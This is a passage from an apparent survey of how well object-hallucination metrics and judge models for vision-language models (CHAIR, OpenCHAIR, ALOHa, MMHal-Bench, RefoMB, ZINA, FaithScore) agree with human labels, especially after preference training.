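People found a false object in 30.8% of answers from each of InstructBLIP and LLaVA 1.5, but the response-level rates on Object HalBench were 25.9% for InstructBLIP and 46.3% for LLaVA 1.5. Unlisted objects could contribute to this mismatch, but the difference in prompts is at least as likely an explanation. Subtracting the MMHal-Bench answers, as in the earlier comparisons, leaves about 31 faulty long descriptions for InstructBLIP and 39 for LLaVA 1.5. People therefore also seem to have found InstructBLIP better on the kind of prompt that Object HalBench uses.

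### Real objects without a label

The labels can be incomplete even for common objects. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) describes a caption that correctly mentions a stove and a bottle. The labels contain only "orange" and "person", so an object-matching score counts the stove and bottle as hallucinations. The paper includes a human evaluation because of concerns about incomplete labels and about judge models.

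CHAIR reduces false alarms by accepting objects mentioned in people's captions as well as those in the COCO labels, but the captions leave things out too. This may have affected one of the original CHAIR study's best-known results, that nearly all the models tested hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object. Dining tables are the only tables COCO labels, so a model's caption that correctly mentions a side table could count as a hallucination if none of the human captions mentioned it. Rohrbach and colleagues do not report how many of these flags were false alarms.

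False alarms do not easily explain why Object HalBench shows larger reductions in hallucination than human checks do. If false alarms are equally common before and after training, they add a similar amount to both rates and make the relative reduction look smaller. They could exaggerate the reduction only if training also removed the statements that cause them, as in the kite example.

### Shorter captions

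The division at the end of the calculation causes a different problem, because a model can lower its score by attempting less. Suppose a model names eight listed objects in each description. It is wrong about 2% of the first four, which are large and central, and about 15% of the last four, which are small or partly hidden. Training then makes it stop after the fourth. If errors are independent of one another, the expected results are:

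| Measure | Eight objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|
| False mentions ($\text{CHAIR}_i$) | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Descriptions with a false object ($\text{CHAIR}_s$) | 51.9% | 7.8% |
| Correct objects per description | 7.3 | 3.9 |

The relative reductions are 76% and 85%, but the model is no better at recognizing objects. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ improves even if the later objects are no harder than the earlier ones. If every object had a 5% error rate, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ would fall from 33.7% to 18.5%, while $\text{CHAIR}_i$ would stay at 5%.

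A caption that names none of the objects on a score's list has no errors for the score to count. Ben-Kish and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a captioning model with reinforcement learning and removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a painting of oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher, the model wrote "a painting of some items". Its captions contradicted human-written captions less often but became generic.

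Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between average caption length and hallucination across their models, but those captions averaged about nine words, so there was little variation to study. Within a caption, the hallucinated object was the sixth word on average, so a model that stops earlier would avoid some of these errors.

Recent studies of longer captions show why researchers should report caption length. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) presents a method that lowers CHAIR but also cuts the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6. Object recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions, fell only modestly, from 0.78 to 0.70, so many of the missing words probably did not name new objects. The CHAIR improvement persisted when all methods had the same maximum length, although this method's captions were still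 shorter. According to the paper, the most important missing control is a comparison of equal-length captions that includes human ratings of quality.

The measured benefit can also depend on the length limit. *VIGOR* (2026) tests a method that changes the order in which a model finalizes the words of its caption. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ fell by an average of 6.5 points across output lengths of 64 and 512, but it fell more at 64. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports CHAIR with average length and an F1 score that combines object precision and recall. These additional measures make it easier to see whether a model is more accurate or just names fewer objects.

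None of these three methods is preference training. The closest evidence for preference-trained models is the earlier comparison of CHiP with ordinary DPO, in which CHiP had both a lower hallucination rate and lower object recall.

### What the original human study tested

Rohrbach and colleagues did compare CHAIR with human judgments, but they asked people which captions they liked, not which contained hallucinations. Crowdworkers rated captions from five models for each of 500 images on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and three ratings were averaged for each caption. The researchers then calculated how closely these ratings correlated with three standard scores that compare a caption with people's captions. They repeated the calculation after adding 1 minus CHAIR to each score:

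| Correlation with human ratings | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score alone | 0.282 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| With $\text{CHAIR}_s$ added | 0.321 | 0.299 | 0.277 |
| With $\text{CHAIR}_i$ added | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.281 |

Adding CHAIR to the standard scores improved every correlation with human preferences, so CHAIR contains some information about those preferences that the standard scores lack. But the correlations remained low, and the study does not report a correlation for CHAIR alone. People may also dislike a caption because it is clumsy or leaves out the main subject. The study supports using CHAIR alongside other scores, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations CHAIR finds.

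### OpenCHAIR

Ben-Kish and colleagues introduced OpenCHAIR, a score that doesn't rely on a fixed list of objects. They had a language model write about 5,000 captions mentioning unusual objects, and an image generator turn each caption into a picture. They checked the caption-image pairs by hand and removed about 3%. The remaining captions cover about 2,400 kinds of object.

To score a new caption, a program extracts its concrete nouns. A language model then uses the original caption to classify each object as present ("yes") or absent ("no") in an image with that caption. The score is the share of "no" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers. It excludes objects for which the model gives any other response, which are under 2% of the total. *AdaIAT* (2026) still uses this method, with 2,000 of the images, to test changes to LLaVA 1.5.

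Ben-Kish and colleagues generated captions with four captioning models and manually checked over 400 object decisions per model for each score. Adding up their results for the four models gives:

| | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Objects checked | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Hallucinated, according to people | 45 | 199 |
| Flagged by the score | 39 | 364 |
| Flagged correctly | 31 | 197 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 99% |
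| Specificity | 99.5% | 89.0% |

The paper reports balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.774 to 0.899 for CHAIR and 0.930 to 0.945 for OpenCHAIR across individual captioning models. That is a fair reason to prefer OpenCHAIR for finding false objects, but balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of a metric's flags are wrong. Nearly half of OpenCHAIR's flags were wrong (167 of 364), compared with about a fifth of CHAIR's (8 of 39). The two checks used different images and objects, so they don't compare the metrics on the same captions.

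CHAIR's 69% also overstates its accuracy, because the check covered only objects that CHAIR had classified and missed false objects outside its list. Ben-Kish and colleagues attribute CHAIR's lower accuracy to its coarse synonym groups.

OpenCHAIR avoids those groups but introduces new false alarms because its image generator adds details that the original caption does not mention, such as a chair in the background. If the model being tested correctly describes the chair, the language model that checks the description against the caption flags the chair as a hallucination. People considered 11.6% of the objects hallucinated, while OpenCHAIR's rate was 21.3%.

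These false alarms can make an improvement look smaller than it is. For two of the captioning models, GIT-Base and BLIP-Large, people found 67 and 31 hallucinated objects, or 54% fewer for BLIP-Large. OpenCHAIR flagged 102 and 75, only 26% fewer, because each model had around 40 false alarms. If preference training leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, OpenCHAIR will understate the relative reduction in hallucinated objects. It could still rank models correctly if they all had a similar number of false alarms.

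CHAIR is of little use for assessing models with very low hallucination rates. In the same data, it wrongly flagged 8 of 1,667 real objects, or about 0.5%. At that rate, about 5% of descriptions with ten real listed objects and no hallucinations would contain a false alarm. RLAIF-V's 12-billion-parameter model had a rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench, so some or even most of its remaining flags could be false alarms. The comparison is rough, because eight cases are few and Object HalBench extracts objects differently.

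### ALOHa

Petryk and colleagues' ALOHa uses real images and measures how similar objects are instead of requiring exact matches. ChatGPT extracts objects and their attributes from the model's caption and from human-written captions, and an object detector adds what it finds in the image. ALOHa then converts each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pairs the objects in the model's caption with those from the other sources so that their total similarity is as high as possible.

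If $s(c)$ is the similarity between object $c$ and its match, the score for the whole caption is

$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c} s(c)$$

A low ALOHa score means that at least one object in the caption has no good match. Calling a dog a "wolf" is a smaller error than calling it a "potato", but CHAIR cannot distinguish the two. ALOHa also ignores objects that the caption describes as possible, and it accepts "fork or knife" if either is present.

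For the human comparison, trained experts marked every unsupported word in 490 captions from four captioning systems. The errors in this dataset, HAT, include wrong actions and numbers as well as wrong objects. Petryk and colleagues had first tried crowdworkers but found the quality of their marks too low. They also tested both scores on two datasets with planted errors. FOIL replaces one COCO object in a caption with a similar one, and nocaps-FOIL does the same with objects from a list of 600.

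| Faulty captions in which the score identified a hallucinated object | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT (marked by experts) | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| FOIL (planted COCO objects) | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL (planted objects from a wider list) | 14.4% | 45.2% |

ALOHa's abstract reports that it identifies 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on HAT. That figure is a difference in percentage points, and ALOHa's result is about three times CHAIR's. The comparison was also slightly harder for ALOHa, because it gets credit only if its lowest-scoring object is a hallucination, while CHAIR gets credit if any object it flags is one.

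Still, ALOHa failed to identify an error in about four fifths of HAT's faulty captions. Some of these captions contain only errors that neither score can identify, such as a cat described as being in the wrong place. CHAIR's 6.7% is far below the 69% sensitivity in Ben-Kish and colleagues' check because HAT includes every type of error, while their check covered only objects that CHAIR had already considered. HAT is the more relevant test for estimating how many errors CHAIR misses in ordinary captions.

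CHAIR's advantage over ALOHa on FOIL is limited in scope because the planted errors come from CHAIR's own list of objects, which suits exact matching. ALOHa's similarity scores separate right from wrong less clearly when the wrong object closely resembles the right one.

Petryk and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate faulty captions from sound ones, using average precision, which is higher when a score ranks the faulty captions first. ALOHa reached 48.6 and CHAIR 36.9, against a baseline of 33.75. RefCLIPScore, which rates how well a caption matches the image and human-written captions but doesn't identify objects, reached 48.4. ALOHa's main advantage over RefCLIPScore is therefore that it can identify the suspect object.

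ALOHa's open vocabulary causes new mistakes. In one caption, ChatGPT extracted "sun" from "sunny day", and ALOHa gave it a low score. "Cloudy sky" was accurate but also scored poorly because people's captions did not mention the sky. In another case, ChatGPT added a "dining table" that was not in people's captions, and ALOHa matched a hallucinated table to it. About 3% of the objects ChatGPT extracted were not in the captions it read. ALOHa also removes repeated objects, so it does not count them.

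*OVFact* notes that ALOHa also favors shorter captions, which have fewer objects to match. Taking the minimum match score adds to this bias, since one poor match is enough to lower the score of a long, mostly accurate description.

Neither of these two human studies tested a preference-trained vision-language model, so the table separates evidence that a miscount happens from evidence about such models. The first ten rows concern CHAIR-type scores.

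| Error or change | Direction | Cause | Evidence | Tested on preference-trained outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object outside the list | Undercount | The score skips it | Strong that it happens; frequency unknown | Not separately |
| Wrong kind of listed object, such as a duck for a goose | Undercount | Broad synonym groups | Moderate: CHAIR missed 14 of 45 false objects, for all causes | No |
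| Wrong position | Undercount | The score checks only presence | Strong: 20.3% of corrected segments | Yes: 7.5% of RLHF-V's answers |
| Wrong number | Undercount | The score checks only presence | Strong: 16.5% of corrected segments | Yes: 14.4% of RLHF-V's answers |
| Extra instance of a real object | Undercount | One label covers every instance | Moderate: clear examples, no rate | Not separately |
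| Wrong attribute or action | Undercount | The score ignores both | Strong: 15.3% of corrected segments | Only within "other" |
| Misread text | Undercount | The score does not read text in the image | Follows from the method; no rate | No |
| Real object without a label | Overcount | Incomplete labels and captions | Moderate: 8 false alarms among 1,667 real objects, for all causes | Not separately |
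| Color, quotation or hypothetical object | Overcount | Word matching ignores context | Weak on frequency: examples only | No |
| Shorter or vaguer caption | Lower rate without better recognition | Fewer uncertain objects | Moderate: length and recall fell along with CHAIR | Partly: recall fell with CHiP, but nobody compared captions of equal length |
| Real object flagged by OpenCHAIR | Overcount | The original caption omits it | Strong: 167 of 1,513 real objects | No |
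| Extraction or matching error in ALOHa | Both | Wrong objects or incomplete captions | Moderate: about 3% extraction errors, plus examples | No |

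## Where do judge models depart from human labels?

A judge model reads the whole answer, so it can in principle catch the wrong positions, counts and colors that object-counting scores miss. How many it catches depends on what it can compare the answer with. On MMHal-Bench, the judge is GPT-4, which is given only text, consisting of some object names, the question and a human-written reference answer.

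The object names come from OpenImages, the public collection that also supplied the photographs, and they are sparse. In one of the five worked examples that Sun and colleagues include in the judge's prompt, a photograph of a smokestack is labeled only "Tree" and "Tower". In another, a photograph of a dog under a beach umbrella has four labels, none of which covers the people in the background. The reference answer therefore has to supply most of the judge's information about the photograph. Sun and colleagues print one sample question for each of the eight types, and the reference answers to these are all one or two sentences long.

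The prompt gives GPT-4 mixed guidance on details that the reference leaves out. Its instructions call for caution because the reference may not cover every object and attribute. But in the beach example, an answer places the dog near the water, and the sample verdict labels this a hallucination because there is no water in the image. The reference doesn't mention water at all. Whoever wrote that verdict could presumably see the photograph, but GPT-4 can't, so the example teaches it to treat a missing detail as a false one. The same answer calls the dog brown, which is also missing from the reference, but the verdict doesn't flag it.

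Details missing from the text GPT-4 receives cause both false alarms and misses. One sample question asks for the color of a fire hydrant's cap, and the reference answer is yellow. Suppose a model answers correctly and adds that a red car is parked behind the hydrant. GPT-4 raises a false alarm if it rejects this claim when the car is there, and misses a hallucination if it accepts the claim when there is no red car. Unless the object labels mention a car, GPT-4 receives the same text in both cases, so its verdict will be wrong in one of them. A better language model would not solve this, because the missing information is about the image.

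The risk grows as an answer adds more detail. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and wrote that a large sign gave the airport's name. The reference says only that a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan indicates an airport in Houston. Sun and colleagues present the answer as an example of a more helpful response. From the text alone, GPT-4 could flag the claim about the sign as doubtful, but could only guess about the baggage claim area.

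### Three assessments of the same judge

Published opinions of this judge range from good to unusable. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The answers came from the larger version of the original LLaVA and from IDEFICS, another open model, but not from LLaVA-RLHF, the model that Sun and colleagues had trained.

If the comparison covered all 192 answers from the two models, GPT-4's verdict differed from the human label on about 12. GPT-4 flagged about 140 of the 192. If all 12 disagreements were false alarms, its specificity was about 81%, and if all 12 were misses, its sensitivity was about 92%. Either would be a respectable result for a judge without access to the image.

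Yu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion when they evaluated RLHF-V. They write that GPT-4 "cannot reliably detect hallucinations" on MMHal-Bench, and they blame the incomplete text annotations. They give no agreement figure, so readers cannot tell whether they saw many more mistakes than Sun and colleagues did or were just less willing to accept them.

For the third assessment, in the later RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues collected answers from six models (LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, GPT-4V, OmniLMM and the two RLAIF-V models) and drew 100 pairs of answers to the same questions. They compared the two MMHal-Bench grades in each pair to get a win, a loss or a tie. A human annotator then marked each result "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 85 of the 100.

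The 85% measures agreement on which of two answers is better, on a scale that also rewards informative answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 94%. The annotator also saw GPT-4's verdict before judging it, which usually makes agreement more likely because an unsure person can simply accept the verdict. Agreement might well have been lower if the annotator had chosen the better answer without seeing the verdict. Nobody tested this effect by showing the annotator some deliberately reversed verdicts.

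All three assessments can be right, because they concern different answers. Sun and colleagues picked questions that made the larger LLaVA hallucinate. Its errors would usually concern what the question asked about, which is the only thing the reference answer is sure to cover. Yu and colleagues tested nine models in the RLHF-V paper, including some that write long answers. The reference is much less useful when a better model gets the main point right but gets an extra detail wrong. This explanation fits how the benchmark works, but nobody has published separate agreement rates for errors in the main point and errors in extra details.

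### RefoMB's longer descriptions

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB to give the judge more information. It has 120 images with three instructions each. The instructions cover eight abilities, including reading text, recognizing details and reasoning about relationships. Each image comes with a written description, and these average 706 words.

GPT-4V first described each image in response to six prompts, and GPT-4 merged the results into a draft. Annotators then added details and corrected mistakes over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students checked each description. During the evaluation, GPT-4 receives the description and two answers, one from the model under test and one from GPT-4V, and judges which answer has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful. The score is the tested model's win rate against GPT-4V, so GPT-4V scores 50% by definition.

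The annotator agreed with 96 of 100 RefoMB verdicts, compared with 85 for MMHal-Bench:

| Benchmark | Wins | Losses | Ties | Annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 38 | 28 | 34 | 85 |
| RefoMB | 45 | 46 | 9 | 96 |

Chance alone is unlikely to produce an 11-point difference, since the 95% margin is about 8 points. Longer descriptions and the number of ties are both plausible causes. MMHal-Bench has only seven grades, and an answer with one mistake can get the same grade as an answer with five. An annotator who noticed the extra mistakes would reject the tie even if GPT-4 had found every mistake. In RefoMB, GPT-4 compares the answers directly, so there are fewer ties.

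Yu and colleagues also cite RefoMB's even split of wins and losses as an advantage. But they drew the pairs from a pool that contained each pair of models in both orders, so wins and losses should be roughly equal on either benchmark. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as MMHal-Bench's 38 to 28 about a quarter of the time, so that split doesn't suggest that the judge is unreliable.

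RefoMB's prompt instructs GPT-4 to treat the image description as complete and to count any information missing from it as a hallucination. It also promises GPT-4 a $100,000 tip for each additional hallucination it finds. Both encourage false alarms if the description has gaps. Even a 700-word description leaves room for disagreement, especially about mood. One printed description says that the picture's tone "tends to be dark" but later calls its colors bright, and one of the three instructions for that image is about its atmosphere.

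Another concern is that GPT-4V wrote the first drafts of the reference descriptions and is also the opponent in every comparison. If it misread an image and the annotators did not notice, the mistake became part of the reference. When GPT-4V repeats that mistake in an answer, the judge will accept it, and a competitor that describes the image correctly may lose. Several rounds of human correction should make this rare.

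The high agreement rate did not make RefoMB rank trained models much like the human labels did. The RLAIF-V paper gives win rates for accuracy on 99 of the instructions for the same eight feedback-trained systems that people checked on MHumanEval:

| System | Human: any error (rank) | RefoMB accuracy win rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 35.6% (1) | 58.1% (1) |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 44.5% (2) | 47.2% (2) |
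| HA-DPO | 53.4% (3) | 39.9% (5) |
| Silkie | 54.1% (4) | 38.9% (6) |
| AMP-MEG | 54.8% (5) | 30.3% (7) |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% (6) | 41.4% (4) |
| POVID | 67.8% (7) | 44.4% (3) |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% (8) | 26.3% (8) |

The rank correlation between RefoMB and the human labels is 0.62, about the same as for Object HalBench (0.64) and a little lower than for MMHal-Bench (0.71). With only eight systems, these differences are not meaningful. POVID ranks third on RefoMB and seventh in the human check, a mismatch like the one with AMBER. The judge may not be the cause, since RefoMB uses different images and instructions. RefoMB also compares numbers of hallucinations, while the human labels record only whether there is at least one, so a model that makes a single mistake in most of its answers would do better on RefoMB than in the human check.

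Yu and colleagues decided against using GPT-4V as the judge, even though it can see the image, because it hallucinates too. They found that it often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. Such a judge might accept the same false objects and wrong counts that it is supposed to catch.

### The same 96 questions, labelled by people and by GPT-4

The two papers by Yu and colleagues allow a rough check of MMHal-Bench's judge on better models. The RLHF-V paper gives human hallucination rates for the 96 questions, and the RLAIF-V paper gives GPT-4's rates. Four models appear in both:

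| Model | Faulty answers, by people | Faulty answers, by GPT-4 | Difference in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% (63) | 62.5% (60) | 3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.1% (50) | 38.5% (37) | 13 |
| RLHF-V | 52.1% (50) | 51.0% (49) | 1 |
| GPT-4V | 31.3% (30) | 28.1% (27) | 3 |

GPT-4's rate is lower than the human rate for all four models, but the difference is tiny for three of them. Those three include LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, the two models trained specifically on human feedback about hallucinations. On this evidence, GPT-4's overall rates for those two were about right.

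A similar total doesn't mean GPT-4 was right about individual answers. If it missed ten of RLHF-V's 50 faulty answers and wrongly flagged nine sound ones, it would still report 49. Neither paper gives the answer-by-answer comparison that would rule this out. Because the gaps in the prompt can lead to both kinds of error, some of the errors seem likely to have cancelled out.

Qwen-VL-Chat is the exception. People found it exactly as error-prone as RLHF-V, while GPT-4 found 12 fewer faulty answers, so a developer relying on GPT-4 would have seen a clear lead.

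The judge may not be responsible for the 13-answer gap, because the two papers may have used different answers. Qwen-VL-Chat's response-level rate on Object HalBench is 43.8% in the first paper and 40.4% in the second, while the other three models' rates are identical. This suggests that Yu and colleagues generated new outputs for Qwen-VL-Chat at some point. If they did the same for MMHal-Bench, the new outputs could explain part of the gap.

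An older set of grades shows larger disagreements, and in both directions. Sun and colleagues' own GPT-4 results also overlap with the human labels in the RLHF-V paper:

| Model | By people | By GPT-4, in Sun and colleagues' grading |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 70.8% | 84% (larger version), 76% (smaller version) |
| InstructBLIP | 64.4% | 58% (both versions) |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 65.6% | 57% |

GPT-4 found more faulty answers from LLaVA than people did, whichever version they checked, but fewer from LLaVA-RLHF. The relative reduction in faulty answers from LLaVA to LLaVA-RLHF is therefore 32% by GPT-4's grades when measured from the larger version of LLaVA, or 25% from the smaller one, but only 7% by the human labels.

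The answers may again have differed between the papers. LLaVA-RLHF's improvement also includes the effects of a newer language model and extra fine-tuning, but the human labels and the judge's grades both cover those changes, so the changes can't explain why the labels and grades disagree about the size of the improvement. The judge seems to have graded the weaker model more harshly and the trained one more leniently, which makes training look more effective than it was. This pattern couldn't have shown up in the 94% agreement rate, because that comparison didn't include LLaVA-RLHF.

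### When the judge changes

LLaVA-RLHF's grades also depend heavily on the grading run. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 2.53 in Sun and colleagues' results, but a model with the same name and size averaged 2.02 in the RLAIF-V paper. That difference of half a grade is about five times the improvement Sun and colleagues measured from preference training.

Differences in the answers or in the version of GPT-4 could explain some of this. OpenAI has retired the version first used as the judge, so researchers can no longer reproduce the early grades exactly. They have to choose a replacement, which may be stricter or more lenient about missing details.

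This is a problem when a paper copies its baseline from an earlier table and grades only its own model. The two versions of *RLAIF-V* report different MMHal-Bench hallucination rates for untrained LLaVA 1.5 7B. Using the higher rate as the baseline and the lower one as the new result could show a 20% relative reduction without any training. Researchers can avoid this by saving the old model's answers and grading them together with the new model's, using the same judge version and prompt.

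### Judges that see the image

Newer judges look at the image themselves. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, in *ZINA*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, tested several of them on marking the exact words that are wrong. For this they built VisionHall, which contains 6,854 image descriptions from 12 models. On a crowdsourcing platform, 211 annotators clicked on each hallucinated word and gave it one of six labels:

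| Error type | All 12 models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.6% | 30.1% | 40.4% |
| Attribute | 31.1% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Number | 10.5% | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Relation, such as position | 9.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Named person or place | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Text in the image | 3.2% | 12.3% | 8.6% |

These are shares of all the errors people marked, not rates per description. For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4V, 70% of the errors were something other than a false object. Misread text made up about four times as large a share of its errors as it did in the whole dataset, perhaps because weaker models seldom try to quote signs. A judge for current models therefore needs to read text in images well, which wouldn't have mattered much for older models.

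Wada and colleagues gave every judge in the test a description to check and a caption written by a person. The judges also received the image, except in a text-only run of GPT-4o. The team included the captions because they consider detecting hallucinations from the image alone unreliable. The captions average 144 words, so they are much longer than MMHal-Bench's reference answers but far shorter than RefoMB's descriptions.

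ZINA, the system built by Wada and colleagues, works in two steps. A detector lists the words it classifies as wrong and the type of each error, and a simple program marks those words in the description. A second model, the reviewer, then uses the context to correct each marked word or leave it unchanged. Both models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL 72B fine-tuned on examples of hallucinations. Wada and colleagues also tried a two-step version of the other judges.

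| Judge | F1, one step | F1, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the image | 27.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 21.3 | 35.2 |
| ZINA | | 45.2 |

The F1 here combines precision (the share of the judge's marks that match a human mark) and recall (the share of human marks that the judge finds). For instance, a precision of 60% and a recall of 36% would give an F1 of 45. Wada and colleagues write that ZINA often marks too little and think this may be because the reviewer is too cautious. Missing errors would make every model's hallucination rate look lower than it is.

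Giving GPT-4o the image raised its F1 by only 2.4 points in the one-step test, so most of its success there came from comparing two texts. In the two-step test, the image raised F1 by almost 10 points. The benefit of the image evidently depends on how the task is set up, and replacing a text-only judge with one that receives the image won't necessarily bring the results much closer to human labels.

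In one printed example, a description of a French bookstore, GPT-4o did not flag the shop's incorrect name. It also marked the word "street" as an incorrect relation and then replaced it with "street".

The F1 scores look poor partly because the test is strict, requiring each mark to cover the right words and have the right label. SHEEP's annotators often disagreed about both, so a perfect score is not realistic.

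Judges do better when they only have to decide whether a sentence contains an error. Wada and colleagues also used MHaluBench, a dataset with human labels for 200 captions and 200 answers to questions about images. The supplement to *ZINA* explains that these labels apply to whole sentences and to the separate claims within them. For sentences, the results were:

| Judge | Faulty sentences flagged (sensitivity) | Sound sentences passed (specificity) |
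|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples in the prompt | 47.7% | 87.7% |
| Gemini, two examples | 71.1% | 83.8% |
| UniHD with a GPT model | 91.0% | 70.8% |
| ZINA | 93.5% | 76.3% |

UniHD checks claims with tools such as an object detector and a text reader. Both UniHD and ZINA found more than 90% of faulty sentences but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the correct ones. These errors can seriously inflate a response-level rate, because a single false alarm makes the whole description count as hallucinated. If ZINA's false alarms were independent, a description with five correct sentences would have a 74% chance of at least one. ZINA could still be useful for comparing the average number of faulty sentences per description.

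A judge model can be very sensitive to its prompt. Adding two examples to Gemini's prompt raised the share of faulty sentences it caught by 23 percentage points. If 40% of a model's sentences were faulty, the rate measured with Gemini would be about 26% with no examples and about 38% with two. A reader comparing results from two papers therefore needs to know that both used the same judge and the same prompt.

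A single agreement rate hides these differences. In *HALP*, a judge's verdicts matched human labels on 97% of 200 examples, which leaves six disagreements. If all six were hallucinations the judge missed, its miss rate would be 6% if 100 of the examples contained hallucinations, but 30% if only 20 did. The second case matters more as models improve and hallucinate less often.

The supplement to *ZINA* reports results by error type on another dataset, HalLoc, which contains planted errors. ZINA's F1 was 0.92 for errors about the scene, 0.82 for objects, 0.71 for attributes and 0.64 for relationships. HalLocalizer, an earlier detector, did better on relationships, with 0.71, and worse on the other three. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes, so the order of the scores is more informative than their values. The order suggests that judges share some of the weakness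 of object-counting scores, in that they find false objects more easily than wrong attributes or positions. Wrong attributes and positions together made up 43% of GPT-4o's errors in VisionHall.

If preference training removes mostly false objects, a judge of this kind would therefore find a smaller share of the remaining errors and overstate the improvement. VisionHall doesn't have the data to test this. Its 12 models include LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat, but none of the systems from the earlier sections that researchers had trained to hallucinate less. GPT-4o and some other recent models probably had some preference training as part of their general training, but the dataset has no versions of them from before it.

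## Does agreement measured on other models hold after preference training?

Researchers who introduce a hallucination score usually compare it with human labels on a few existing models. Developers then use the score to measure how much preference training improved a different model. This measurement is reliable only if the score also agrees with human labels on the new model and on how much that model changed.

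### What the validation studies compared

The broadest comparison comes from Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, who borrowed their approach from the way psychologists assess tests. They ran 20 versions of nine open models on several existing benchmarks. An expert in language processing then reviewed the responses to 100 random prompts from each benchmark and recorded whether each response contained a hallucination. From these verdicts the researchers calculated each benchmark's criterion validity, with $S$ as the benchmark's results and $S_{\text{human}}$ as the expert's:

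$$r(S, S_{\text{human}}) = \frac{\text{Cov}(S, S_{\text{human}})}{\sigma_S \, \sigma_{S_{\text{human}}}}$$

The first version of the paper used GPT-3.5 for benchmarks that need a GPT judge. A later version, *Measuring the Measurers*, used GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | What the models write | Validity, first version | Validity, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes-or-no answers | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no part | Yes-or-no answers | 0.93 | 0.93 |
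| AMBER, CHAIR | Descriptions | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Descriptions | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Free-form answers | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free-form answers | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Free-form answers | 0.94 | 0.96 |

GAVIE, like MMHal-Bench, uses a language model to grade each answer. Yan and colleagues argue that grading is too hard for current language models. The judge in their own 1,600-question benchmark, HQH, decides only whether an answer contains a hallucination. The much higher values for MMHal-Bench and GAVIE in the later version suggest that a weak judge caused much of the problem. A validity figure therefore applies only to a benchmark used with a particular judge.

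Each benchmark was compared only with human labels of responses to that benchmark. POPE's 0.96 means that its accuracy closely follows the reviewer's verdicts on answers to POPE questions, which is unsurprising because every question has a known answer. POPE's score can differ from the reviewer's verdict when a model adds an explanation. In one example, a model correctly answered that there was a backpack but said it was on the ground next to a truck. POPE counted the answer as correct, although a woman was wearing the backpack and there was no truck.

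A high value for yes-or-no answers is therefore weak evidence about long descriptions. Even two benchmarks with high validity can rank the same models differently. In the first version's results, 17 model versions have both a CHAIR score on AMBER's descriptions and a hallucination rate on HQH, and the two scores correlate at only about 0.25. If both had been validated against the same human results for the same models, their correlations of 0.89 and 0.94 with those results would require them to correlate with each other at 0.69 or more. The smaller BLIP2 model shows how this can happen. Its AMBER descriptions were about ten words long and had the third-lowest CHAIR score, but it had the highest hallucination rate on HQH, 67.4%.

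The human labels may also be less thorough than the correlations suggest. Yan and colleagues report that the expert needed about three hours per benchmark. If that time covered all of the models' roughly 2,000 responses, the expert spent about five seconds on each, which is enough to check a "yes" but not a 100-word description. A hurried reviewer might notice false objects but miss wrong positions or colors, which would make CHAIR look more valid than it is.

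The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only twenty model versions. OpenCHAIR's correlation of 0.68 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.9, and even that interval assumes that four versions of InstructBLIP are independent models.

### Agreement on single answers

In *FAITHSCORE*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the FaithScore metric with human judgments of individual answers. ChatGPT first separates the parts of an answer that describe the image from those that interpret it, then splits the descriptive parts into single facts. A vision model checks each fact against the image, and FaithScore is the share of facts it accepts.

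Three annotators checked 180 answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP in the same steps, starting by correcting the facts ChatGPT had extracted. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 based on its share of false facts. FaithScore correlated with these ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR (with its sign reversed, so that higher is better). Annotators found an average of 11.3 facts per answer, but CHAIR found only 2.4 objects, so it did not cover most of what people checked.

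FaithScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, which leaves a lot of disagreement about individual answers, although Jing and colleagues describe it as high. Using facts that people had corrected raised the correlation only to 0.58, so most of the remaining disagreement came from later steps, such as checking the facts against the image. The human ratings followed the same procedure as the score, which probably increased their agreement.

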